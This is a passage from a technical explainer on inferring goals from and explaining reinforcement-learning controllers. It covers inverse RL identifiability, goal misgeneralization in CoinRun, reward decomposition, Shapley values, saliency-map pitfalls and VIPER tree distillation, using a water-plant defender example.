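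At the optimum, u(a) equals c′(p(a)) plus a constant that is the same for every option on the list. Because c′ is increasing, more probable options have higher utility whatever the cost function is, and any two options keep the same order on every list that contains both. The sizes of the utility gaps depend on the cost function. With c(p) = p ln p, the probabilities in the first section's table imply that the utility of doing nothing is 0.5 higher than that of resetting host 1 and 2 higher than that of resetting tank 1. With c(p) = −ln p, the gaps are 1.2 and 11.4.

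An engineer has an advantage over an economist here because the engineer can read the cost function in the training script. But if the training objective included future entropy, the u that the engineer recovers is the soft value, not the expected return.

### Listing an action twice

Suppose waiting and resetting a host are equally good, and a softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. An engineer then adds a second button that performs the same reset. All three options have the same value, so each gets 1/3. The probability of a reset rises to 2/3, even though the plant and the objective haven't changed.

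In 1960, Debreu raised an objection to Luce's rule that economists call the duplicates problem. In the version by Gul and colleagues, a traveler chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time and doesn't care what color the bus is. If buses in three colors are available, the traveler might plausibly still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20% of the time. The train is then the most probable single option, even though the traveler usually chooses the bus when the only options are the train and one bus. Luce's rule can't produce this pattern because it would raise the total for buses to 82%.

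Gul and colleagues propose a repair in which the chooser picks an attribute first and then an option that has it. If the attribute "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, the chooser picks "bus" 60% of the time, and the buses divide that 60% between them. *The Luce model with replicas* (Faro, 2023) offers a simpler model for the same purpose. Gul and colleagues stress that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser, because a red bus and a yellow bus are different options for someone who cares about color. An analyst of a controller can use a firmer definition, under which two buttons are duplicates if they have the same effects in the simulator.

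In an entropy-trained controller, listing an action k times has the same effect on its total probability as raising its value by α ln k. At α = 1, a reset that is listed twice and has a value 0.5 below waiting gets a total probability of 0.55. At the usual coefficient of 0.01, a second copy has the effect of raising the value by only 0.007, which matters only for near ties. Training for return alone doesn't remove the effect. If all listed actions start equally probable and waiting and resetting are equally good throughout, the natural gradient preserves the 2-to-1 ratio of resetting to waiting.

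*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) changes the training objective to fix this. The usual entropy bonus for taking an action is −ln π(a|s). When each action has only one possible outcome, the paper replaces π(a|s) with the total probability of all the actions that lead to the same next state, so that duplicates count as one action. To find the duplicates, it trains a second network to predict the action from the states before and after it. The method compares only next states, but two actions may lead to the same state and earn different rewards. Anyone interpreting a trained controller should therefore compare the rewards as well before adding the probabilities.

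### Many rewards for one policy

The value of each action doesn't by itself identify the controller's goal, because it depends on what happens later, which will change if the plant gets new pumps or a new kind of attacker. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer would therefore want the reward itself, which allows predictions about behavior in other settings.

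Unfortunately, many rewards fit the same behavior. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a run that starts in s₀, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so all action values in a state s fall by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. Soft values also fall by Φ(s), so the softmax probabilities don't change either. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result for optimal policies in 1999, and engineers use it for reward shaping, adding hints to the reward to speed up training. If runs end after a fixed time, the potential must be zero at the end.

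The two rewards can look very different even though they have the same optimal policy. Suppose the original reward is −10 for every step that begins with a tank corrupted, and the discount factor is 0.99. If Φ is −1,000 while the tank is corrupted and 0 otherwise, the new reward for a step in which the tank stays corrupted is −10 − 990 + 1,000 = 0. The new reward is −990 when an intruder corrupts the tank and +990 when the defender repairs it. The original reward penalizes ongoing damage, whereas the new one penalizes only the break-in and rewards the repair.

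Preferences are even harder to infer from policies that always take the same action in a given state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal. To get a usable answer, their method picks the reward that most clearly separates the observed actions from the alternatives, but that criterion is part of the method and doesn't come from the data.

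Action probabilities contain more information. Cao and colleagues prove that if a policy is exactly optimal for return plus entropy, the rewards that fit it are those of the form

r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state and E is the average over next states. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy fixes n(k − 1) of them and leaves n free. For a defender that saw all 7,500 states of Le and Stadler's model and had seven actions, the policy would fix 45,000 numbers and leave 7,500 open.

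Setting v to zero gives r = α ln π(a|s). Under this reward, the controller's only "goal" in each state is to do what it already tends to do. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make a similar assumption, that the demonstrator is short-sighted.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze which ambiguities are harmless for which uses. All the rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula lead to the same best actions in the original environment, but they can lead to different ones elsewhere. For example, if an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 5 for every attempt and a reward of 10 for every success fit the same policy. If new equipment makes success rarer, the action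 becomes less attractive only under the second reward.

### Several environments or discount factors

Comparing controllers trained on the same reward under different conditions, such as different discount factors, can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Suppose action A gives a reward of m immediately, action B gives a reward of x one step later, and there are no other rewards. With α = 1, the log-ratio of A's probability to B's is m − γx. A controller trained with γ = 0.5 gives both actions the same probability, so m = 0.5x. This could mean m = 1 and x = 2, or m = 2 and x = 4. Another controller, trained on the same reward with γ = 0.9, has a log-ratio of −1.6. Subtracting the two equations gives 0.4x = 1.6, so x is 4 and m is 2.

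Cao and colleagues prove the general result that two policies optimal for the same reward, under different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also compares experts who share a reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when the differences are not enough to identify the reward. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, observing the two policies cannot distinguish the new reward from the original.

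Small errors can also make the answer badly wrong. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log-ratios changes x by 0.25. If the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.91 instead, the same error would change x by 10. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so errors of this size can easily occur.

Using the theorem on one's own controller is also somewhat circular, because an engineer who can retrain it with another discount factor already has the reward function. The results are more useful to outsiders who observe several controllers, or people, that share an unknown reward. An engineer usually wants to know instead what the finished network will do in conditions that training never covered.

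### Mistakes or unusual goals

Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions. In the first section's table, the defender usually does nothing even though resetting the host has a higher value. An observer who assumes the defender is optimal will infer a reward under which doing nothing is best, and so mistake a training error for part of the goal.

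*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. If the observer assumes a softmax of action values, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policy as long as the agent's most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones. The sizes of the gaps don't affect this. The defender in the table doesn't meet that condition, but the probabilities alone don't show this.

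Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavior solves this problem. They split an agent into a reward and a "planner", a procedure that turns a reward into a policy. Observers see only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing whatever the agent does
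- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which makes its reward as low as possible, with a penalty for doing whatever the agent does
- a planner that ignores its reward and follows a fixed rule, with a reward of zero
- a planner with particular flaws, with a sensible reward such as low costs at the plant

These pairs agree in every possible situation, so testing the agent in new ones doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, doesn't help either. Any pair that produces the policy also describes it, so the pair can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. A few extra lines turn that shortest description into any of the first three pairs. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, while the sensible one has to specify particular flaws and may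 well be longer.

The theorem holds only up to a fixed number of lines that depends on the programming language, so the sensible pair could still be the simplest in some cases. But the theorem shows that we can't rely on simplicity to identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that they can't derive these from behavior alone.

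Other researchers have tried to supply such assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built specific human failings into the planner, such as false beliefs and giving in to temptation, and inferred preferences given those failings. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but their method needed an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it.

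The argument is weaker for a trained controller in one respect. The engineers wrote the reward, so they can measure returns and call an action a mistake when it scores worse than an alternative. This is the assumption Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, and it is reasonable. But it defines mistakes relative to the engineers' objective, so it doesn't settle whether the network now pursues a different goal that used to coincide with that objective.

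### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of behavior that fits two goals equally well. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agent played well, but its goal could have been either to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

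When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles competently, so it had not simply broken down in an unfamiliar setting. Randomizing the coin's position in just a few percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to head for the coin.

Before that test, the action probabilities could not have shown which goal the agent was pursuing. On a training level, a high probability of jumping to the right is consistent with either goal. The two rewards are equal in every situation the agent had met, rather than differing by a potential, so even perfect knowledge of the agent's behavior on those levels would not distinguish them.

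Moving the coin creates a second environment, but Cao and colleagues' theorem does not apply, because it assumes that each policy is optimal in its own environment. The CoinRun network was optimized for one arrangement and then run in another. An observer who treated its new behavior as optimal would infer a reward for reaching the end. The observer could then predict the network's next actions fairly well, but would be wrong about the reward that trained it. The inferred reward might also be too specific, because an agent that heads for the end wall and one that just keeps moving right would behave the same on most levels. Telling them apart would take levels of another shape.

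### What "preference" can mean for a controller

Whether the CoinRun agent prefers the end of the level to the coin depends on what a preference is, a dispute older than reinforcement learning. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2008) defend the view that a preference summarizes choices and implies nothing about what goes on in the brain. In this sense, the agent does prefer the end of the level, on the levels where it has been tested.

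The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so the same choice can come from opposite evaluations. At the water plant, a defender might do nothing because its input suggests there is no intruder, or because its training penalized intrusions too lightly compared with resets. The best KTH agent has an explicit estimate of the intruder's progress, so an engineer can at least check which situation it was responding to, but the agents that work from raw packet counts have no separate estimate to inspect.

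Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) suggests a position in between, that attributing goals to a system is justified if doing so reliably predicts what the system does. By this standard, "it wants the coin" was a good attribution only during training, while "it heads for the end" works both during and after training. The standard doesn't require any part of the network to represent the end of the level.

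A forum post, *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?*, proposes testing trained policies against the axioms of decision theory, as experimental economists test people. According to the post, passing would show only that a policy acts as if it maximized some utility, and a policy that fails isn't necessarily safe. The post also describes such tests as likely to be easier than studying the network's internals but much less useful.

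For most practical purposes, the behavioral meaning is enough if the speaker states the conditions. Others can check the claim that the defender waits more often than it resets in these 200 states. Saying that the defender "wants to avoid resets" also implies a prediction about what it will do after the plant changes. A record of its choices in the old plant can't support that prediction, but new tests under the changed conditions or evidence from inside the network can.

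## Explaining why one action was favoured over another

Suppose a robot's controller gives two actions the same probability. Both have a value of 4, but action A gets +5 for progress and −1 for safety, while action B gets +1 for progress and +3 for safety. The tie is correct, since neither action serves the objective better, but A is attractive because it is fast and B because it is safe. Anyone who has to approve the controller would want to know this, but they can't learn it from the probabilities.

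"Why did the water-plant defender reset host 1?" also has several right answers, depending on which alternative the asker has in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another, called the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when another country with the same drought did not. India's failure to build up food reserves may explain that difference.

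Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If traffic jumps at both host 1 and host 2 and the defender resets host 1, the jump at host 1 can explain why the defender reset host 1 rather than doing nothing, but not why it chose host 1 over host 2, because host 2 had a jump too. An engineer who asks about that choice needs to be told of a difference between the hosts, such as a larger jump at host 1.

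The philosopher David Lewis proposed a looser test, which requires an explanation to cite something that caused the event and would not have caused the foil. The jump at host 1 passes this test for both questions, since it would not have made the defender reset host 2. Lipton objects using Lewis's own example, in which Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. If Oxford had also invited him, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice.

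Lipton leaves open what to do when there are several differences and some work against each other. This is usually the case for a controller, and the methods below handle it differently.

An explanation of a controller should be faithful, so that whatever it implies about the controller's choices is true when checked. It should also be useful, addressing the contrast the person has in mind in terms they can act on. A printout of every weight in the network is perfectly faithful but almost useless. Finding out whether explanations help people requires experiments with users.

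### Splitting the value by type of reward

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) train a controller to estimate a separate action value for each type of reward. If the reward is a sum of parts, the action value is a sum too:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Subtracting the parts of one action's score from the matching parts of another's gives the reasons for and against the second action. For the robot, action A scores 4 higher than the alternative on progress and 4 lower on safety.

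Le and Stadler's costs split naturally into those for intruders on hosts, corrupted tanks and resets. The totals below come from the invented table in the first section, and the parts are invented too.

| | Intruder on hosts | Corrupted tanks | Resets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset host 1 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Do nothing | −7 | −10 | −3 | −20 |
| Difference | +1 | +4 | −3 | +2 |

With a dozen types of reward, such a list gets too long to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here that set contains only the advantage of 4 on tanks, which exceeds the disadvantage of 3 on resets. The shortened explanation is that resetting the host prevents enough tank damage to outweigh the extra resets.

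The parts must all describe the same future behavior. Juozapaitis and colleagues illustrate why with an earlier algorithm, HRA, which learns each part as if the controller will pursue only that type of reward from then on. They tested it in a small grid with gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ended the episode. The HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, collecting neither reward. It estimated the value of the gold as if it would fetch the gold next, and the value of the treasure as if it would take the treasure next, so any move that kept the episode going seemed to be worth both.

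The remedy is to choose the next action by the total and update every part as if the controller will take that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts then converge to the correct values when the controller stores them in a table. No such proof exists for a neural network, but in the grid, where they could compute the true values, the errors shrank almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large.

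They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. Near the landing pad, the agents' choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, should cancel when comparing actions in the same state. If the shaping part differs a lot between two actions, either the shaping isn't potential-based or the network has estimated it badly.

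The split also exposed a training bug that a single total would probably have hidden. HRA's network predicted large positive values for some types of reward that could only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

A Q-learning controller that takes the action with the highest total computes its decision from these parts. An analyst can test a reason by deleting its part from the totals. Without the tank column, resetting has a value of −12 and doing nothing has a value of −10, so the controller would do nothing.

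A PPO policy is harder to explain this way. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to actor-critic algorithms, in which a critic estimates values and a separate policy chooses the actions. The parts then explain the critic's estimates. For the defender in the first section, a decomposition would explain why resetting host 1 has a higher value than doing nothing, but not why the defender usually does nothing anyway.

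Forced-action rollouts can check the parts for either kind of controller. The simulator only has to record each part of the reward separately, which takes no extra runs. But the method needs a reward with meaningful parts, so it can't be used for a game that only gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

### Comparing when the consequences arrive

An action value also hides timing. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) explain a single action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it. For rewards, this means splitting the value by time step:

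Q(s,a) = Σ_k γ^k E[r_k | s,a]

where r_k is the reward k steps later. Resetting the whole plant and doing nothing could have the same value, one because it costs 12 now and the other because a tank is likely to fail in ten minutes. If a technician will arrive in five minutes, an operator has good reason to wait, and the two totals would not have revealed it.

*Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* retrains existing Q-learning agents for Atari games to forecast future rewards, with minimal effect on how well they play. The forecasts can show when an agent expects a reward and how a different action would change later rewards.

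Comparisons of this kind describe what would happen if the controller did B instead. Like action values, they assume the controller goes back to its usual policy after the first step. An analyst can check them against forced-action rollouts by averaging the rewards at each step instead of adding them up.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

None of this identifies the inputs that the decision depended on. The most developed method for doing so uses Shapley values, a tool from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats the controller's input features as the players and the probability of an action as the payoff.

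A simplified defender might have two inputs, the traffic at host 1 and the traffic to the control units. In one situation, it resets the host with a probability of 0.9. If neither input is known, the probability is 0.2, the average over all the situations the defender meets. It is 0.6 if only the host traffic is known and 0.3 if only the control traffic is known.

An input's contribution is the change in probability when it becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known:

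- Host traffic adds 0.4 if it comes first (0.2 to 0.6) and 0.6 if it comes second (0.3 to 0.9), for an average of 0.5.
- Control traffic adds 0.1 if it comes first (0.2 to 0.3) and 0.3 if it comes second (0.6 to 0.9), for an average of 0.2.

The contributions add up to 0.7, the whole difference between 0.2 and 0.9. For n features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

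where C runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(C) is the probability of the action when only the features in C are known.

Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions. The contributions add up to the total change. Two features that always make the same difference get equal credit. A feature that never makes a difference gets none. If a controller follows one policy part of the time and another policy the rest, its contributions are the same mixture of the two policies' contributions.

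These conditions are reasonable, but the contributions don't show whether the inputs reinforce each other. In the original case they do, since they add 0.4 and 0.1 separately but 0.7 together. If the four probabilities had been 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, each input would have added the same amount whether or not the other was known, yet the contributions would still have been 0.5 and 0.2.

The contributions compare the defender's current behaviour with its average behaviour, which may not be the comparison a reader wants. Host traffic's contribution of 0.5 helps explain why a reset is more likely now than usual. To explain why the defender favours resetting over doing nothing, an analyst can compute contributions for both actions and subtract those for doing nothing from those for resetting. If doing nothing is the only alternative, its contributions are −0.5 from host traffic and −0.2 from control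 traffic. Host traffic then contributes 1.0 to the gap between the two probabilities and control traffic contributes 0.4, which together move the gap from its average of −0.6 to +0.8.

### What it means for an input to be unknown

The network always receives all its inputs, so an analyst has to define what it would do without some of them. Beechey and colleagues show how much this choice matters using the example of a car that navigates by road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and reads 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and reads 2 miles.

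Two cars could both turn right at the first junction but use its sign differently. Car A relies on the arrow alone and turns at random when the arrow is hidden, while car B turns right if either the arrow or the distance is visible. For the right turn, the arrow contributes 0.5 and the distance 0 in car A, but each contributes 0.25 in car B. Someone who watched the cars drive past fully visible signs could not tell them apart.

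When a network has only received complete signs, there are two common ways to fill in missing inputs. The conditional method averages the network's output over the situations it encounters that share the known inputs. On this route, a distance of 10 miles always comes with a right arrow, so the method gives both inputs equal credit, even if the network ignores the distance. The marginal method takes the missing inputs from other situations, even if they don't fit the known ones. It gives an ignored input no credit, but it feeds the network signs that don't exist, such as a left arrow with 10 miles, and the network's output for those signs may be meaningless.

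Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method, partly because a neural network usually makes at least some use of every input. The method suits someone who wants to know which inputs carry the information behind an action, but not an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails. If the distance display broke, a car that ignored it would drive on as before, however much credit the conditional method gave the display. The engineer can predict the effect of a failure more reliably by changing the input and running the controller than by using either kind of average.

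### Influence on actions, results and forecasts

The same arithmetic can divide up more than an action's probability. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three quantities it can divide: the agent's behavior, the outcome of that behavior, and predictions of the outcome.

To explain an outcome, they calculate the expected return when the agent lacks some inputs in the current state but has all of them in every other state. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The arrow contributes to the car's right turn but not to the return, which is 8 either way. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 with the arrow and 4 with a random turn, so the arrow contributes 5 for car A.

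One way to explain a prediction is to ask how each input changes an estimate of the return while the agent's behavior stays the same. The clearest example is a game of tic-tac-toe between two perfect players, in which the agent must block a line immediately or lose. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because the agent might not block without seeing them. But they get no credit for the prediction, because every game between these players ends in a draw, so the forecast is the same whatever is on the board.

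Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, to a network's value estimates. According to Beechey and colleagues, the results explain the network's prediction, and it is a mistake to read them as an explanation of the agent's choices. In tic-tac-toe, a reader who did so would conclude that the agent's most urgent move had nothing to do with the marks on the board.

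Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. The KTH defender's six packet counts have 64 combinations, but the 24 counts from four periods have about 16.8 million. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a second network to predict the contributions. In theory this network can learn them exactly, but in practice its predictions need to be checked for errors.

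Engineers already use these methods on industrial controllers. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a controller for compressed air. The paper averages each input's contribution over many decisions to find the important inputs, plots how each contribution changes with its input to check whether the pattern is physically plausible, and breaks down single decisions to examine unusual cases.

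Under the conditional method, each input's contributions to the probability of an action average exactly zero over all the situations the controller meets, because the method measures them relative to the average. A measure of an input's overall importance therefore has to ignore the signs of its contributions or focus on selected situations.

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning. For the simplified defender, an analyst could vary the host traffic in the simulator while holding the control traffic fixed. If the probability of a reset barely changes, the 0.5 came from information that the two inputs share.

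### Saliency maps and the tunnel in Breakout

Some controllers receive images, and a list of contributions for thousands of pixels would be unreadable, so analysts often use a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the image. They can make one by calculating how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the logits, or by blurring one small patch at a time and measuring how the logits change. The map shows which parts of the image affect the output when someone alters them, though people tend to read much more into it.

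In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents playing Atari games. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also tried to explain its behavior. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind using versions of the games they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the map lights up around it. One possible explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the whole brick pattern moves sideways, but it faded as the pattern moved left and grew stronger as the pattern moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did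 not restore the original highlighting.

In Amidar, a maze game, the on-screen score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it at random. The agent's results got worse by different amounts, but the score's brightness on the map barely changed. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play, but the brightness didn't show how.

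They also tested the impression that enemies light up as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness were at most weakly related, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness.

These are three case studies with one type of agent, so they can't show how often saliency maps mislead. The Breakout map may even have been accurate, if the agent had learned something about that part of the screen but no general rule about tunnels. In that case, people misinterpreted the map. The tests are evidence against inferring explanations from maps more than against the maps themselves.

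Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form falsifiable hypotheses, and then editing the game to test them. Each hypothesis should state which objects the map highlights, what the agent has therefore learned to recognize, and how it will behave as a result. Editing the game is better than blurring pixels because the result is still an image the game could produce. The edit must also be narrow. Moving the player, for example, changes its distance from everything else, so a change in behavior would have many possible explanations.

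Simpler checks can rule out some bad maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map looks the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares maps made by different methods. But several methods can highlight the same regions and still lead people to the same wrong explanation.

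Another common test works for any method that ranks inputs by importance. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes removing the inputs ranked as critical and checking whether the agent's performance falls. Removing the other inputs should make little difference. *XRL-Bench* (2024) includes similar tests that measure the change in the network's output. These tests have the same weakness as the marginal method, because a controller with half its inputs blanked out is in a situation it has never encountered and may fail for that reason alone. A fairer test compares the effect with that of blanking out the same number of inputs at random.

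### Situations in which the choice would change

Sometimes a simpler way to answer "Why didn't it reset the host?" is to describe a situation in which the controller would have reset it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) calls this a counterfactual explanation, which identifies what has to change in the input for the output to change. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, notes that such methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

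To find a counterfactual state, an analyst looks for the smallest change to the state s that puts action b ahead of action a:

minimize d(s, s′) subject to π(b|s′) > π(a|s′)

where d measures the size of the change. For example, suppose a defender's log-ratio between resetting host 1 and doing nothing is

−4 + 0.02x + 0.01y

where x is the number of packets at host 1 and y the number sent to the control units. With x = 120 and y = 100, the log-ratio is −0.6, so the defender leans toward doing nothing. It would lean toward resetting if x were more than 30 higher, or if y were more than 60 higher, or if x were 20 higher and y more than 20 higher.

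All three answers are true. Lipton describes the same looseness in everyday questions about how the past would have differed if a later event had turned out differently. If a match had not lit, for example, we can't say whether anyone would still have struck it. Asking for the smallest change narrows the answers down, but which change is smallest depends on how the analyst measures size. By packet count, adding 30 to x is a smaller change than adding 60 to y. But if x normally varies by about 10 packets and y by about 100, the change in y is an ordinary fluctuation, while the change in x would be very unusual.

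The altered state should also be one that could occur. The best KTH agent works from a summary of its 500 guesses about the network, and changing one number in that summary could produce a combination that no set of guesses would give. It is safer to change the traffic, update the guesses as usual and see what the agent does.

An analyst can easily check that a counterfactual state is faithful by running the controller on it. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur, but that in ordinary life we have to settle for comparing it with a similar case. An analyst with a saved simulator state and a fixed network can come very close to this ideal. The result holds only for the state tested, though, and the analyst needs forced-action rollouts from the altered state to find out whether the change of action would be an improvement.

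### Fluent explanations and correct ones

Language models can turn the output of all these methods into readable text, but a readable explanation can still be unfaithful to the controller. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three controllers to play Crafter, an open-world game. One got extra reward for progress toward diamonds, another got extra reward for carrying many items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. Knowing how people usually play Crafter is therefore not enough to explain what a particular controller does.

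The comparison covered 41 questions, such as why a controller made a pickaxe instead of a sword. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of the form "if the state changed like this, the controller would do that." Kim and colleagues then made the changes, ran the controller and counted the correct predictions.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency, from 0 to 1 |
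|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that chooses and uses the tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of its own draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with claims tested on the controller | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model's tools included SHAP, a search for counterfactual states and a way to edit the state directly. Neither these tools nor reconsidering its draft improved its explanations much. Breaking the draft into separate claims and testing the doubtful ones did help. For example, to test the claim that the controller made a stone pickaxe in order to gather iron, the program can remove the iron and check whether the controller still makes the pickaxe. It then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail. On "why" questions, this procedure raised the share of correct predictions from 0.13 to 0.54.

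The predictions are drawn from the explanations, so an explanation that claims less can be easier to pass. The winning method also had an advantage because it involved checking claims by editing states, as the scoring did. Even so, more than half of its predictions were wrong. The least faithful explanations in the table were among the most fluent, so a reader could not have used writing quality to identify the better ones.

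Testing claims with one edit at a time can also miss inputs that matter. Car B turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the distance of 10 miles. If an analyst hides only the arrow, the car still turns right, so the arrow seems not to matter. Hiding only the distance makes the distance seem irrelevant too. The car's behavior changes only when both are hidden. Shapley values avoid this error because they are calculated using every combination of inputs, and here the arrow and the distance each get 0.25. Packet counts at a water plant may overlap in the same way when a single scan raises several of them, so an analyst should change such inputs together as well as separately.

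## Replacing the network with a controller people can read

An engineer can train a much simpler controller to imitate a network instead of explaining the network one decision at a time. This is called distillation, and the simpler controller is called a surrogate policy. Anyone who can read the surrogate policy can work out what it will do in any situation.

Many surrogates are decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests that end in actions. A small tree for the water plant might reset host 1 if there is more than a 57% chance that an intruder has fully inspected it, and otherwise do nothing. It has three nodes: one test and two endings, called leaves. Other surrogates are formulas or short programs.

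If engineers replace the network with the surrogate, the surrogate has to control the plant well, whether or not it behaves like the network. Matching the network's behavior is necessary when they keep the network in service and use the surrogate to explain it.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

The simplest way to distill a network is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to the recordings. But a small mistake can take the tree into a state the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, solves this by letting the tree run the system and labeling the states it reaches with the network's actions. VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also considers how much each mistake would cost:

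1. Run the network and record each state with the action the network takes.
2. Give each state a weight equal to the return that the worst available action would lose there.
3. Draw a training set from all the data so far, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the new tree and record the states it visits, but label each one with the action the network would have taken.
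5. Add these states to the data and repeat from step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is the action's value under the network's policy, V(s) is the value of letting the network choose, and the minimum is over all actions.

The weight comes from action values because action probabilities don't necessarily show how much an error reduces the return. Bastani and colleagues prove that the tree's return falls short of the network's by the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the states the tree visits, where a is the tree's action. Choosing a different but equally good action adds nothing to this sum, but one disastrous choice can account for most of it.

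Their example is a corridor with 99 squares on each side of the start. A side door at the second-to-last square on the left leads to a prize of 300, and the right-hand end has a prize of 299.5. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A tree that always walks left matches this policy in 99 of the 100 squares it visits, but it misses the door and gets nothing. A tree that always walks right differs from the policy in 99 of the 100 squares it visits, but it gets 299.5.

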